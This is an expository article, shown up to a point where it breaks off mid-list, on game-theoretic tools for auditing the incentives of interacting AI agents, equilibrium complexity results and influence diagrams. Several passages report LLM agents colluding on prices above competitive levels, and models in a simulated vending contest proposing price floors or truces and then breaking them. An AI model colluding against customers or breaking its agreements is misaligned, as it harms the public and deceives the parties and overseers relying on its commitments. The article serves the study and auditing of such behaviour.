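# Strategic analysis of many interacting AI systems: what can be computed, and whether it can support audits of incentives

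## Games, equilibria and what an incentive audit asks

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one decision-maker's best choice depends on what others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists have since used it to study firms, auctions, wars and treaties. It applies equally well to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision and are now usually built on large language models (LLMs). When these agents set prices, bargain or share work with one another, each agent's results depend on what the others do.

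An incentive audit checks whether a setting rewards an AI system for behaviour that its overseers want to prevent, such as fixing prices with a rival. Inspecting the system alone is not enough, because the reward comes from the setting and the other agents in it. Game theory provides the definitions for this check, and a very small example can introduce most of them.

### Two sellers, two prices

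Two pricing agents, A and B, sell the same product. Each chooses a low or a high price without seeing the other's choice. If both price low, each earns 2, and if both price high, each earns 3. If only one prices low, it takes most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. In the payoff table below, A's earnings come first in each cell.

| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
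| **A prices low** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A prices high** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A *strategy* is an agent's full rule for acting. Here an agent can price low, price high, or randomise between the two. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for every agent, so the four cells correspond to four profiles. A *best response* is a strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. If B prices high, A earns 4 by pricing low and 3 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. Pricing low is therefore A's best response in both cases, earning 1 more than pricing high, and the same is true for B.

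A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Low/low is the only one in this table. Both agents would earn more at high/high, but either could then raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by cutting its price. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses as its main worked example while calling it atypical. In most games, no single choice is best against everything the other agents might do, and many games have several equilibria.

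An agent's *deviation gain* is the most it could gain by changing strategy alone, which is what its best response would earn minus what it earns now. At high/high that is 4 − 3 = 1, and at low/low it is 0. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) calls this regret, a word that other researchers use for a measure on records of past play. An *approximate equilibrium* is a profile in which no agent's deviation gain exceeds a stated small amount, usually written ε. Pricing low earns 1 more than pricing high whatever the rival does, so an agent that prices high with probability p has a deviation gain of p. Two agents that each price high 5% of the time are therefore in an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.05.

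Which cells of the table pass depends heavily on ε. If ε is 1, they all do, including high/high. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) rescales all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so that a given ε is at least measured against a fixed range.

### When the agents meet again

Real sellers set prices repeatedly, so a strategy becomes a rule for reacting to everything that has happened so far. For example, an agent might price high until the other agent prices low, and then price low forever. Let the discount factor δ be the value now of one unit earned a round later. Against an agent that follows this rule, always pricing high is worth 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Pricing high is worth at least as much whenever δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.95 the two values are 60 and 42, so two agents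 that follow the rule are in a Nash equilibrium with high prices in every round. Two agents that always price low are also in equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

LLM sellers have behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In a representative run from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0, prices settled quickly at the competitive level of $1.47 across ten runs.

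An auditor cannot tell from prices alone which strategies produced them. Suppose δ is 0.95 and the record is a long run of high/high. Both agents could produce this record by following the retaliating rule, in which case neither can gain by switching. They could also produce it by pricing high whatever happens, in which case either one could undercut forever and collect 80 instead of 60, a deviation gain of 20.

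An agreement to keep prices high does not change the payoffs unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Game theorists call promises without such a penalty cheap talk. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all the runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

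### Order of play and private information

A payoff table leaves out who moves first and who sees what. A *game tree* adds this information. Each node is a point at which someone chooses, each branch is a choice, and the payoffs are at the ends of the final branches. Suppose A posts its price first and B sees it. B's strategy must now specify a reply to each price it might see, so B has four strategies instead of two. We solve the tree by starting with the last choice. B earns more by pricing low whichever price A has posted, so A will get 2 from a low price and 1 from a high one, and prices low. The order of play doesn't change the outcome here, but in many games it does.

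B's decision after seeing a high price is a *subgame*, a part of the game that can be solved on its own. If B cannot see A's price, its two decision points form one *information set*, meaning B cannot tell them apart and must act the same way at both. An analyst can then no longer solve them separately.

Agents may also hold *private information*, such as their own costs or how badly their owners need a sale. The tree then starts with a chance event that only one agent observes, and a strategy must cover everything the agent might learn. Private information alone can cause bargaining to fail. A seller that does not know what a buyer would pay has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, so some sales that would have benefited both sides do not happen. In the Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) attribute these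 failures to incentives rather than lack of skill, and warn that general advances in AI may not remove them.

### Shared signals and pure conflict

In a Nash equilibrium, agents randomise independently, if at all. A *correlated equilibrium* allows them a shared signal. A mediator draws a profile from a distribution and privately advises each agent of its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by ignoring its advice when the others follow theirs. Roughgarden gives the example of a traffic light. A driver who stops gets 0, and a driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops and −5 if the other also goes. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. A driver with a green light knows that the other has a red one, and a driver with a red light knows that going means a crash, so both obey and each gets 1/2 on average.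 Without the light, in the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/6 and gets 0 on average.

A mediator cannot sustain high prices when the two sellers meet only once, because an agent advised to price high still earns 1 more by pricing low. In other games a shared signal could change the outcome, and among AI agents it need not come from a mediator. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can correlate agents' decisions without explicit communication. This could happen with two copies of one model, since they have so much in common.

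Two-player games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, are much easier to analyze. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows these probabilities. The minimax theorem shows that every such game with finitely many choices has a single value, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent it from exceeding, no matter who commits to a strategy first. Every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and the standard technique of linear programming finds one quickly. A developer can therefore perfect an agent for such a game without knowing whom it will face.

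Most of these properties fail outside two-player zero-sum games. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, for example, but a strategy from one is dangerous among drivers who follow the other. Adding a third player is enough to lose the properties, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. Roughgarden observes that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who has a single strategy and whose payoff is minus the other two players' total. The new game is as hard to solve as the original. Pricing, bargaining and sharing work all leave room for joint gains or joint losses, so they are seldom two-player zero-sum games.

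### How fast the table grows

A game with n agents and k strategies each has kⁿ strategy profiles. Twenty agents with five strategies each have 5²⁰ profiles, about 9.5 × 10¹³, and each profile has twenty payoffs. A computer that evaluated a million profiles a second would take about three years. If the agents are interchangeable, so that payoffs depend only on how many of them choose each strategy, there are 10,626 distinct cases. This reduction does not apply to a market where different firms run different systems.

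Five is also a small number of strategies. Suppose A and B play the two-price game for three rounds. A strategy must set a price for each of the 21 possible histories (1 + 4 + 16), so each agent has 2²¹ strategies, about two million. Over ten rounds there are 349,525 histories. Nobody could list all the strategies of an agent that reads and writes free text.

Wellman and colleagues report that analysts have formally specified games only when the game is artificial, such as a board or card game, or when they have reduced a real situation to a highly stylised version. Even with a complete payoff table, analysts would have no known fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

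### What can go wrong, and what an auditor asks

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one of their experiments, they trained one GPT-3.5 model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. *Conflict* occurs when agents whose goals only partly overlap reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. In the GovSim benchmark, where LLMs share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations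 adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers.

The models in the first two of these cases are several generations old, and according to the report, miscoordination should become rarer as systems grow more capable. The report does not predict the same for conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

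The two-price game contains both of these more persistent failures. Low/low is conflict from the sellers' side, since both would earn more at high/high, but high/high is collusion from the customers' side. The table doesn't determine which of the two an audit should look for, so the overseers have to decide that first.

An auditor may want to know what the setting rewards, whether a particular system would gain by behaving differently, or what the whole group will do. The first question is about rules and payoffs, and an auditor can study it before anyone deploys a system. For example, the two-price game rewards low prices when played once but can reward high prices when patient agents play it repeatedly. To answer the second question, the auditor takes the other agents' strategies as given and calculates how much the system would gain by deviating. This requires far less information than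 the full payoff table, but the auditor must know how the other agents would react. The third question requires a forecast. An equilibrium provides one only if the agents are close to an equilibrium and, when there are several, the auditor knows which one they are close to.

An answer to one of these questions may not help answer another. Developers build AI agents as optimisers, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that nobody can be sure what the agents are optimising, and that few tests of agents in groups exist. The paper also cites research suggesting that pricing algorithms may collude because they explore too little and discard competitive strategies too early. The resulting high prices would be an accident of how the algorithms learn, so an audit of the payoffs alone would miss them.

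Measuring what the group does still requires an answer to the first question. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) expresses prices as a percentage above or below the Nash equilibrium price. Averaged over seven runs, the prices of two LLM-controlled firms with no regulator stayed above the Nash price even after stabilising. Adding a third party to the market changed how demand was divided, so the experimenters needed a different Nash price for comparison.

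Researchers disagree about how to get any of these answers when the full payoff table cannot be obtained. Some would map which decisions depend on which and solve the game in pieces. Others would run a simulator, or the systems themselves, to estimate a payoff table for a manageable set of strategies. Advocates of machine learning let algorithms play against one another many times and accept an approximate equilibrium. Auditors can also leave the game unsolved and test each system's records for regret, which is how much more the system would have earned under some other rule if everyone else's recorded moves had stayed the same. Some critics doubt that equilibrium, exact or approximate, reliably predicts what AI agents will do.

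## How hard equilibria are to find and to check

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and strategies has at least one equilibrium, as long as agents may randomise. His proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Fast here means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for games in general, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

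### A search that always has an answer

Researchers often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. That label suits questions whose answer may be no, such as whether a school can timetable its classes without a clash. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined another class, PPAD, for certain searches that are sure to succeed but may take a very long time. Its standard problem is *end of the line*.

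Arrows join a finite set of points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Point 0 has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line, and that line must end somewhere. The task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. For example, if there are eight points with arrows 0→5→3→6, 2→7 and 1→4→1, then points 2, 6 and 7 are all valid answers.

This is trivial with eight points. It becomes hard when there are 2ⁿ points and the line is described by two short programs instead of a drawing, one that computes the next point and one that computes the previous point. Following the line from its start always works eventually, but if n is 100, the line may have about 10³⁰ points, and a computer taking a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years.

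*On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) defines PPAD as the class of search problems that always have a solution and can be translated quickly into end of the line, with a second fast translation that turns the answer back into a solution of the original problem. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it in this way, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to PPAD. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

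### From lines to games

Finding an equilibrium belongs to PPAD because of how Nash's proof works. Nash defined a function that shifts each agent's probabilities in a profile towards strategies that would give it a higher payoff. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that this function leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists. To search for one, an analyst can divide the space of profiles into tiny cells and label each corner by the direction the function moves it. A rule for stepping from one cell to the next then traces lines through the cells. One end of one line is a known starting point, and every other end is a cell close to a fixed point.

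Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse, that a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would also solve the end-of-the-line problem. They drew the lines inside a box and defined a continuous function whose fixed points lie only at the ends of the lines. They then constructed a game that computes this function, using each agent's probability of choosing an action to represent a number.

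Three agents are enough to copy a number. Agents X, Y and W each choose 0 or 1, and X and Y choose 1 with probabilities x and y. W earns 1 if it chooses 0 and X chooses 1, or if it chooses 1 and Y chooses 1. Y earns 1 if its choice differs from W's. Suppose y is less than x in an equilibrium. Then W does best by choosing 0, so Y does best by always choosing 1, which makes y equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. If y is greater than x, W chooses 1 and Y always chooses 0, which is also a contradiction. So y equals x in every equilibrium. If W, when it chooses 0, instead earns 1 for each of two input agents that chooses 1, then y equals the sum of their probabilities, up to a maximum of 1. Similar groups of agents can multiply and compare numbers.

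The original proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two-player games in 2006. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) cites three-player games with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. These probabilities can't be written as fractions, so the PPAD results for three or more players concern approximate equilibria with a very small ε.

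### Worst cases and typical cases

PPAD-completeness means that a method that found equilibria quickly in every game could also solve every end-of-the-line problem quickly. It does not show that any particular game is hard, or that hard games are common. The games in the proof are constructed to encode a computation, and the proof does not show whether markets or negotiations among AI agents resemble them. Becker and colleagues note that there are many practical algorithms without a guarantee of polynomial time, including one that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. An analyst with a two-player payoff table of moderate size can reasonably try one of these algorithms.

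Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, either. Some of the best evidence that they are comes from cryptography. According to *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022), PPAD problems are hard if two problems that cryptographers rely on are both hard. The first, learning with errors, is to recover hidden numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. The second, iterated squaring, is to square a number a very large number of times and find the remainder after dividing by another number.

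### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium is enough for many purposes, and a modest ε might make one easy to find. The results below are for payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Payoffs in the two-price game run from 1 to 4, so the gain of 1 from deviating at high/high becomes 1/3.

Polynomial-time algorithms do exist when ε is fairly large. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest ε guaranteed for two players fell from about 0.339 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.31 in October 2026. At the 2008 value, high/high counts as an approximate equilibrium. At the newest value it does not, but two sellers each pricing high 92% of the time would still be in one. An audit for collusion needs a much smaller ε. For k players, the guaranteed ε is 1 − 1/k, which is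 0.9 for ten players.

For smaller values of ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method in 2003. Suppose we draw roughly (log N)/ε² strategies at random from each player's mix in an equilibrium of a two-player game with N strategies each. Playing the drawn strategies with equal probability earns almost the same on average, so some pair of lists of this length must be an approximate equilibrium. The method checks every pair, which takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps. For a fixed ε, this is *quasi-polynomial* time, slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The method is still impractical, because with 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, each list has about 700 entries even without the constant factors, and the number of possible lists has hundreds of digits.

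Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that no algorithm can do much better if PPAD-ETH is true. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that solving end of the line takes about 2ⁿ steps when its two programs have total length n, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes about N^(log N) steps in the worst case for some small fixed ε. The weaker assumption that PPAD problems cannot all be solved in polynomial time would not be enough for this argument. If the two-player problem at a fixed ε were PPAD-complete, the method of short lists would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

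PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that OpenAI proved that hypothesis false in October 2026. Deng and colleagues explain that this does not contradict PPAD-ETH, because the new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors and PPAD-ETH already allows for reductions of that size.

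#### OpenAI's proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

OpenAI had proved a more directly relevant conjecture in September, about circuits whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1 and whose gates copy, add or compare them. The circuits may contain loops, so solving one means finding a fixed point. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that finding values that satisfy every gate to within ε is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

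Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays hard for some fixed ε even if some fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. This is called the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that this fraction cannot be above 1/5 unless all of PPAD is easy. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes two forms of the conjecture. The weaker form only requires the translation from end of the line to take polynomial time. The original form, which OpenAI proved, also requires the translation to be quasilinear, so that it hardly increases the size of the problem. This matters for running times because a translation that squared the size of the problem would reduce a lower bound of 2ⁿ steps to 2^√n.

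In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) assumed both the conjecture and PPAD-ETH and showed that the method of short lists is close to the best possible even for greater accuracy (smaller ε). Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time. Since OpenAI's proof, this result depends only on PPAD-ETH.

#### Large errors with more players

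Rubinstein's lower bound applies at some small ε, which left open whether finding an approximate equilibrium might be easy at a larger ε for any fixed number of players. Deng and colleagues closed most of that gap in October 2026. They showed how to turn the problem of finding a good approximate equilibrium in one game into finding a very poor one in another game with more players.

Each player of the new game picks a sequence of profiles from the original game. At each position in the sequences, a filter scores every profile by how well its strategies would do against the current mix of choices, then cuts the weight of low-scoring sequences until a fixed fraction q of the total remains. A player earns 1 if its sequence is never cut and 0 otherwise. After t positions the average payoff is at most qᵗ, which is close to 0 when t is large.

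If nearly all the remaining weight at some position is on profiles with close to the best score, the mix at that position gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game. If there is no such position, a player that switched to the best-scoring profile everywhere would almost certainly avoid every cut. Its payoff would rise from near 0 to near 1, so the players could not have been in even a poor approximate equilibrium.

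The translation works for any fixed ε below 1. No player can gain more than 1 by deviating on this scale, so an ε of 0.99 is a very weak requirement. Under PPAD-ETH, finding a profile that meets it still takes more than polynomial time once the number of players passes some constant. The result also holds if only a small fixed fraction of the players have to meet the requirement. It does not apply to very small groups, because the 1 − 1/k guarantee reaches 0.9 for ten players.

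The translations in these papers are theorems that need no assumption, but the conclusion that no fast algorithm exists depends on one. For PPAD-hard problems, the assumption is that some problems in PPAD cannot be solved in polynomial time. For approximate equilibria with a fixed ε and a fixed number of players, the assumption is PPAD-ETH, which is still needed after OpenAI's September proof.

### Sparse networks

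Few agents interact with every other agent, so describing only the interactions that exist can take far fewer numbers than a full payoff table. In a *graphical game*, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If 1,000 agents have two actions and three neighbours each, every agent needs a table of 2⁴ = 16 payoffs. The whole game then takes 16,000 numbers, while a full payoff table would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ action profiles.

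An equilibrium can be hard to find even when the game has a short description. The number-copying agents described above already form a sparse network, since each responds to only one or two others. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2022) obtained much stronger results in *Pure-Circuit*, using a simpler kind of circuit whose wires carry 0, 1 or an undecided value. They proved that in graphical games with two actions per agent, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2. This threshold cannot be raised, because an agent that picks its two actions with equal probability earns the average of their payoffs, which is never more than 1/2 below the better one.

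Rubinstein proved that the problem remains hard in even simpler networks, although only for some small ε. Each agent in these networks has two actions and at most three neighbours, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-agent games. OpenAI's proof strengthens this result by showing that the problem is PPAD-hard in such networks for some fixed ε even if a fixed fraction of the agents are allowed to gain any amount by deviating.

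How fast a game can be solved depends more on the shape of the network than on the number of links. The games that Becker and colleagues list as having efficient algorithms include those on trees and those on networks where no agent has more than two neighbours. An analyst who maps which decisions affect which can therefore expect a faster solution only if the map has a shape that an efficient algorithm can handle.

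### Correlated equilibrium as the easy alternative

A mediator makes the mathematics simpler, at least for games in a payoff table. The unknowns are the probabilities p with which the mediator draws each profile. For each agent, each action a that the mediator might advise and each alternative a′, the agent must not gain by switching:

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a′, s) − u(a, s)] ≤ 0

The sum runs over every combination s of the other agents' actions, and u is the agent's payoff. All the payoffs are known numbers, so these conditions form a linear programme, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the two-price game, the condition for advising A to price high is p(high, low) + p(high, high) ≤ 0, so the mediator can never give that advice. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same conditions, but its agents randomise independently, so each p is a product of unknown probabilities and the problem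 is no longer linear.

With twenty agents and five strategies each, a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy only 400 conditions, but computing it involves 5²⁰ unknowns. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden got around this in 2008 with an algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope". It works on the dual problem, which has one unknown for each condition, and searches for a solution that is known not to exist. Each failed attempt yields a profile in which the agents randomise independently, and some weighted mixture of these profiles is a correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that the method needs a fast way to compute expected payoffs and a reasonably short list of strategies for each agent. Repeated play makes these lists too long. A seller in the two-price game already has about two million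 strategies after three rounds.

#### Polytope games

Anagnostides and colleagues showed in October 2026 that correlated equilibria can lose their computational advantage over Nash equilibria when strategy sets are large. They studied *polytope games*, in which each agent chooses a point in a region bounded by linear inequalities, such as a way of dividing deliveries among routes. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete.

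Their proof starts from a game between an imitator and a second agent. The imitator earns most by choosing the same point as the second agent, and the second agent earns most by applying some function f to the imitator's point and choosing the result. In a Nash equilibrium, both agents are at a fixed point of f. A mediator has more freedom and could, for example, rotate its advice around a cycle in which f maps each point to the next. To prevent this, the researchers slow f down, so that it moves each point only a small fraction of the way to its original destination. A short cycle then has to be so small that every point in it is almost fixed. The proof rules out more complicated patterns of advice by requiring the same pattern to work at several speeds at once.

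The hardness result applies only to small errors and to answers given as a list of at most polynomially many profiles. The researchers proved it outright for exponentially small errors. For errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game, they relied on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI's proof establishes. For a fixed error ε, other researchers' algorithms run in polynomial time, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially with 1/ε. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, shows without any unproved assumption that learning can also be slow. For some strategy sets, any learning rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the set's dimension to guarantee a small *swap regret*, which is how much more an agent could have gained by the best rule for replacing every use of each action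 with another action.

#### Game trees

In a game tree, whether a player follows a mediator's advice can depend on when the player receives it. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one player can take 1.25 and stop, or continue to a second stage, where the mediator flips a fair coin between outcomes worth 2 and 1 to that player. If the player learns the result only at the second stage, it will continue, because continuing is worth 1.5 on average. If it receives all its advice at the start, it will stop whenever the coin has picked the outcome worth 1, and the plan fails.

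| Equilibrium sought | Finding any one | Deciding whether one exceeds a target for total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two-player payoff table | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| Correlated, payoff table | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Correlated, game tree, advice at each decision | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Correlated, game tree, all advice at the start | In PPAD | EXPTIME-hard |

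The entry "In PPAD" comes from Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. They assume players remember their own past moves and observations. Their method finds a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces it to a short list of profiles, and uses a linear programme to adjust the probabilities so that they form an exact correlated equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. It is equally hard if the list of profiles has to be shorter than limits the paper specifies, but without those limits it could still turn out to be easy.

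Finding the best correlated equilibrium is much harder. An auditor faces this problem when asking how much total profit a group of sellers could sustain with a shared signal. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* that the problem is PSPACE-hard in game trees with many players and chance events. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also built a game tree of modest size whose best correlated equilibrium has to mix exponentially many profiles. Horn later strengthened the result to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Unlike the conclusions about PPAD, this one needs no unproved assumption.

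Some equilibria are easier to find. Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, found exact equilibria of game trees in polynomial time by letting agents depart from their advice only according to linear rules. Anagnostides and colleagues can efficiently approximate a correlated equilibrium in games with a fixed number of rounds and a few players who all see the current state, even when the mediator gives all its advice at the start.

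### Checking is easier than finding

These results all concern finding an equilibrium, and checking a given profile is much easier. An analyst who has the payoff table and every agent's strategy can compute one agent's deviation gain by working out what each of its options would earn. With two agents and 1,000 strategies each, this takes about a million multiplications per agent, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

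An analyst can find an agent's best strategy in a game tree by treating the other agents' moves as chance events with known probabilities, then working backwards from the endings and choosing the best action at each of the agent's decisions. In the three-round pricing game, this means working through 21 histories instead of comparing two million strategies. This works only if the agent remembers its own past moves and observations.

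If the payoffs and the other agents' strategies are known, an auditor can therefore measure how much one system would gain by behaving differently, even in a game that nobody can solve. A suspected collusive arrangement is also easy to test once the auditor has specified it as a strategy profile. Ruling out every such arrangement is harder, because even for a two-player payoff table, deciding whether any Nash equilibrium gives the players more than a stated total is NP-complete.

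### Games with fast algorithms

Two-player zero-sum games are the best-known easy class. Linear programming solves them exactly when they are written as payoff tables, and also solves their game trees if both players remember their own moves. Some of this extends to games that are close to zero-sum, as measured by the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices. This rank is 0 when the game is zero-sum. Exact equilibria remain easy to find at rank 1. At any fixed rank, an equilibrium with error ε can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, but finding one with exponentially small error is PPAD-hard from rank 3 upward.

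In a *potential game*, a single number, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent that changes its strategy alone. In the two-price game, the potential is the number of agents that price low, because switching from high to low always gains 1. Congestion games, in which agents choose among roads, servers or other resources that get worse with use, are also potential games. If agents take turns improving their payoffs, the potential keeps rising until they reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Becker and colleagues warn that this can take exponentially many moves. Finding such an equilibrium in a congestion game is complete for PLS, another class that researchers believe has no fast general algorithm.

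An approximate equilibrium of a potential game is easier to find. With n agents and payoffs between 0 and 1, the potential can vary by at most n, because each agent's change of strategy shifts it by at most 1 and at most n such changes lead from any profile to any other. If agents move one at a time, and only when they gain more than ε, they stop after at most n/ε moves. With 20 agents and ε = 0.05, that is at most 400 moves.

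Equilibria can also be easy to find in games with many interchangeable agents, known as *anonymous games*, if there are few strategies. When the number of strategies is fixed, algorithms by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of agents, for any fixed ε. The problem can be hard without this limit on strategies. Deng and colleagues constructed hard games that treat all players identically but give each of them a very large number of strategies.

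## The case for modelling which decisions depend on which

Potential games and anonymous games are quick to solve because their payoffs follow a simple pattern. Many real situations follow a different pattern, in which each participant sees only part of what is happening and cares about only a few of the others. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) drew this pattern as a graph and used it to split a large game into small ones. Koller and Milch (2003) wrote in a journal version with the same title that game trees and payoff tables "obscure much of the structure of real-world games".

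The main example is a road that builders are extending from north to south, with plots of land on both sides. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build there. The owner's payoff depends on that choice, on a private fact about the land, and on what stands to the north, to the south and across the road. The owner can see only the two plots immediately to the north. With n plots, a game tree has to branch on n private facts and n decisions, so if each has three possible values, the tree has 3²ⁿ endings. A list of what each owner sees and cares about grows only in proportion to n. An owner is also indifferent to a plot ten places away, but an analyst could discover this from the tree only by noticing that the same payoffs recur across a huge number of endings.

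### The Tree Killer diagram

A *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID) has three kinds of node: chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a chance event comes from something that affects its probability. An arrow into a decision comes from something the decision-maker sees before choosing, and an arrow into a payoff comes from something the payoff depends on. The arrows never form a loop.

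Koller and Milch introduce MAIDs with a story about two neighbours. Alice may build a patio, which would be worth more to her if Bob's tree did not block the view of the sea. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor has come but not how healthy the tree is. The table below lists the arrows, with each person's payoffs merged into one node.

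| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Alice's decision | nothing |
| Sick | Chance event | Poison |
| Doctor | Bob's decision | Sick |
| Dead | Chance event | Sick, Doctor |
| Patio | Alice's decision | Poison, Doctor |
| Alice's payoff | Payoff | Poison, Patio, Dead |
| Bob's payoff | Payoff | Doctor, Dead |

The analyst supplies probabilities for the chance events and numbers for the payoffs. The agents supply a rule for each of their decisions, giving the probability of each action for every combination of things the agent might see. An agent's strategy is the set of rules for all its decisions. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram contains only uncertain events, which makes it a Bayesian network, a standard model for calculating probabilities. The analyst can then use it to calculate each agent's average payoff.

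### Testing whether one decision relies on another

Decision D *relies on* decision D′ if a change in the rule at D′ can change which rule is best at D. Bob can decide whether to call the doctor without knowing how likely Alice is to use poison, because he sees whether the tree is sick and the poison has no other effect on its survival. But Alice needs to know Bob's rule before she decides whether to use poison, since a doctor might save the tree.

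Koller and Milch found a test for reliance that uses only the arrows. It looks for an *active path*, a route through the diagram along which information can flow, given what the decision-maker already knows. The route may follow arrows in either direction. Whether information can pass through a node Y in the middle depends on how the arrows meet there:

- In a chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z), information passes unless Y is known.
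- In a collider (X → Y ← Z), information passes only if Y, or something downstream of Y, is known.

The rule for colliders is less intuitive. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated. But once we know that a car won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

To test whether D relies on D′, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Add a new node with an arrow into D′. It stands for the choice of rule at D′.
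2. Treat D, and everything its owner sees when choosing, as known.
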